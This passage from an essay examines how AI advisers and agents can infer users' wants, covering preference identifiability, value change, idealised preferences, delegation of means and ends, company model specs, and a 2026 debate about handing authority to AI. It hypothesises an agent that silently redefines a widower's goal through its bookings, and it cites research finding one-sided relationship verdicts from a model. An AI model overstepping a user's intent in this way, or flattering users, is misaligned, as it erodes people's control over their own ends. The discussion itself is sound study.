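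In the proof, a person's behaviour depends on a reward function, R, and a *planner*, p, which turns the scores in R into behaviour and includes any mistakes the person tends to make. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R), and many different pairs of p and R produce the same π. The table gives four explanations for a smoker who says every morning that he wants to quit and lights a cigarette every evening.

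| What he wants (R) | How he chooses (p) |
|---|---|
| To say he wants to quit and then smoke | Always does what serves his wants best |
| The exact opposite of that | Always does what serves his wants worst |
| Nothing | Follows fixed habits that serve no aim |
| To quit | Mostly chooses well but gives in to cravings |

All four explanations fit everything he does, so watching him for another year would not show which is right. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, does not solve the problem either. The first three rows are very simple because they do little more than restate his behaviour. Most people would believe the last row, but it needs a detailed account of how cravings make him act against what he wants. Asking him would not settle it, because his answer is more behaviour, and it is evidence of what he wants only if people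 usually tell the truth about themselves.

People ordinarily rely on shared assumptions, such as that regret is often a sign of a mistake and that nobody tries to fail at everything. The proof shows that developers have to build such assumptions into a system, and that some of them are open to dispute. It does not show that other people's wants are unknowable. Franklin and colleagues note that commercial recommender systems learn mainly from what people do, because what people say they like is less useful for predicting their behaviour. Such a system would treat the smoker as wanting cigarettes.

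### The Anchoring Problem

An AI adviser can discuss such assumptions with the person concerned. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025) compares AI advisers that follow a fixed creed, such as Calvinism or utilitarianism, with personalised ones that help people live by their own values. Lang prefers the personalised kind, partly because it can change as its users do. But this creates what Lang calls the *Anchoring Problem*. When a user's values seem to change, the adviser can "chase the horizon" by adopting the user's current values, or "drop anchor" by keeping to the original ones. The choice between Carroll and colleagues' real-time and initial rewards is similar.

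Lang's adviser would keep one model of the user as they are and another of the person they hope to become, and would give advice meant to bring the two closer. Suppose a lapsed vegetarian hopes to give up meat again, but a generous family she is staying with offers her a meat dish. She asks the adviser what to do, and it reminds her of the person she said she wanted to be. She replies that this does not sound like her at all.

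The adviser may have misunderstood her from the start, or she may have changed her mind. Or she may still think she should not eat meat and be looking for an excuse to eat it. Philosophers call acting against one's better judgement *akrasia*. Lang suggests that if she says she *never* held those values, the adviser has probably misunderstood her, and that if she says she *no longer* holds them, she has probably changed. But she could say either if she were making excuses.

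Lang draws on Agnes Callard's work to suggest that the adviser should normally support the values a person has endorsed after thinking about them. But there have to be exceptions. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery even though he believes it is wrong. An adviser that held Huck to his considered beliefs would have told him to turn Jim in.

Lang therefore proposes *co-reasoning*, in which the adviser asks what has changed and why, explains anything that seems inconsistent, and lets the user question it in return. A sudden and important change that the user can barely explain would need more justification than a small one with an obvious reason. The adviser could not forbid anything, but it could decline to revise its picture of the user until they had justified the change.

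This is much what a good friend would do. In July the law student's assistant could ask why they no longer wanted to be a judge, and then help them apply for teaching courses. But co-reasoning depends on people being able to explain how they have changed, and Huck couldn't have. Participants in the choice-blindness experiments gave fluent reasons for choices they had not made, so the adviser might also accept a well-expressed excuse. And an adviser that keeps using an old picture of someone puts some pressure on them to stay the same, which a confident person will find easier to ignore than an anxious one.

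Lang accepts Ruth Chang's view that options can be on a par until the person commits to one. An adviser could help the student see that law and teaching were on a par, recall what had attracted them to each and describe what each would involve, but it could not find out which one the student "really" preferred, because there would be no answer until the student committed to one.

### What a better-informed self would want

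The vegetarian may also be wrong about the kind of person she should hope to become. Some philosophers therefore appeal to *idealised preferences*, which are what a person would want if they were fully informed and had reflected well.

In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and wants a glass of milk. He does not realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. Railton imagines an improved Lonnie, Lonnie-Plus, who knows everything relevant about Lonnie's body and situation and makes no mistakes in reasoning. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids instead. For Railton, what is good for Lonnie depends on what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want. Lonnie-Plus is not dehydrated, so he may want something different for himself.

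Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, applied a similar idea to humanity as a whole in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that an extremely powerful AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. It would act where those wishes largely agreed and hold back where they conflicted.

Connie Rosati argues in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that nobody could be fully informed in the way these accounts require. To compare two lives properly, a person would have to know what each is like from the inside, which may take different temperaments. A woman choosing between joining a convent and running a busy restaurant might need to love silence and routine to appreciate the first life fully, but find them unbearable to appreciate the second. Remembering one life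 while living the other would not be enough, because she would remember it from the point of view of the person she had since become. Rosati also asks why the real woman should accept the judgement of a fully informed self so different from her.

Railton's theory partly answers this, because the informed self asks what would be good for the real woman, given her temperament. The woman can also learn a lot from nuns and restaurant owners without becoming either. But if her choice would change her temperament, as L. A. Paul thinks having a child can, there is no fixed temperament to judge the choice by.

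Joe Carlsmith raises a different problem in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021). There are many ways to idealise a person, and they may lead to different preferences. The woman might reflect alone or with friends, for a week or for a thousand years, and might read the case for the convent first or last. She could let her idealised self pick the best method, but she would already need a method to work out what that self would pick. Carlsmith concludes that people cannot leave all such questions to an ideal version of themselves, and may have to decide some on their own.

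Franklin and colleagues make the related point that favoring conditions such as calm reflection and plenty of time is itself a preference about how to form preferences. Some people think their true preferences come out when they are emotional, and they might reject what they would conclude after calm reflection.

An AI system can still tell Lonnie about the milk. He wants to feel better, and every reasonable way of idealising him would correct the same mistake. Idealisation is much less reliable for settling someone's final ends, because the result depends more on which way of idealising them is chosen. If the assistant told the law student that their ideal self would be a judge, it would be presenting one of several possible answers as a discovery.

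### Keeping the ends and handing over the means

If AI systems are better at correcting mistakes about means than at deciding ends, an obvious division is for people to choose the ends and AI to choose the means. Aristotle's physician, who takes health as given, works this way. The division works well when the end is definite. Someone who only wants to be in Prague by Friday for under two hundred pounds loses little by letting an AI agent pick the train.

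Most of the ends people care about are vaguer. Suppose a widower tells an AI agent that he wants to stay close to his grandchildren, who live four hours away, and asks it to arrange everything. It could book a visit every month, set up a video call each evening for him to read them a story, or sell his house and find him a flat in their street. Each option reflects a different idea of what being close means. By choosing between them, the agent would be *specifying* his end, to use Richardson's term, as well as finding a way to achieve it.

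The agent could ask him before making any choice that affected what his end was. That would prevent the worst mistakes, such as selling his house without asking, but the agent would have to judge which choices those were. It might treat the dates of his visits as a detail and always book school holidays, when the fares were low and the children were away at camp. No single booking would seem worth asking about. After two years he would have seen much less of them than he had meant to, without ever deciding to.

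He may also care about some of the means for their own sake. Choosing the birthday presents himself may be part of what he values about being a grandfather. If so, an agent that chose them for him would be taking over part of his end, even if it chose better presents.

Letting an AI handle the means could also affect what ends people come to have. If, as Klemick says, people come to care about things by acting on them, they may need to do some of the work themselves. If software had made the stingy woman's donations for her each month, the charities would have received the same amount, but she might never have become generous.

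These problems do not rule out delegation. People already hand vague aims to architects and wedding planners, who show them sketches and revise the plans when they object. An agent could work the same way, showing the person options early and often. But the person would have to stay attentive, and many people will use an agent because they want to avoid that.

### What the companies say

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how they want their models to treat users' goals. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) explains the five values around which OpenAI reorganised its document, the Model Spec. The basic one is faithfulness to human intent, and the others are minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's models should serve what people value, within limits set by OpenAI and subject to human oversight, and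 should normally treat a person's instructions as the clearest sign of what that person values.

In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to consider what users immediately want, the goals behind their requests, the standards they have not mentioned, and their autonomy and wellbeing. For example, if a user asks Claude to fix one bug, Claude should mention any others it notices, because the user presumably wants the whole program to work. If the user wants the bug fixed in a way that Claude thinks is poor, Claude can say so but should do it the user's way. Anthropic calls the goals behind requests "final goals", but a working program is usually a means to something else rather than a final end in the philosophers' sense.

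Both companies want their models to look beyond the literal request and give weight to people's agency. OpenAI's document puts more emphasis on intent and treats instructions as the main evidence of it. Anthropic's relies more openly on what people would endorse. It accepts a user's reliance on Claude if the user would approve of it on reflection. Claude can therefore write code for someone who doesn't want to learn programming, but should take a different approach with someone who does. The document also says that if Claude would not be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong.

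Neither approach avoids the difficulties of judging what someone wants. Instructions are good evidence until they conflict, as Alice's did over fast food. Asking what she would approve of on reflection leaves open which reflection counts. The documents also describe the companies' aims, which may differ from what their models do. For example, the one-sided verdicts on relationships that Sharma and colleagues found date from only a month before Anthropic published the constitution.

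In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about handing decisions to AI on a much larger scale. Mills (2026), in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also cited a February interview in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that people would want to turn over "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI. But Amodei has also said that people should stay in charge of many decisions even if the decisions are worse as a result. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI objected to a handover. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported Amodei's reply that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said that AI should remain subject to legitimate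 democratic processes, and he distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that Amodei's own writing and statements by other Anthropic leaders suggest otherwise. Amodei's distinction is clearest for tasks with definite ends. What a cancer drug has to do is fairly clear, but an AI system asked to distribute a country's resources fairly would have to decide what "fairly" meant, and so would be doing some of the governing.
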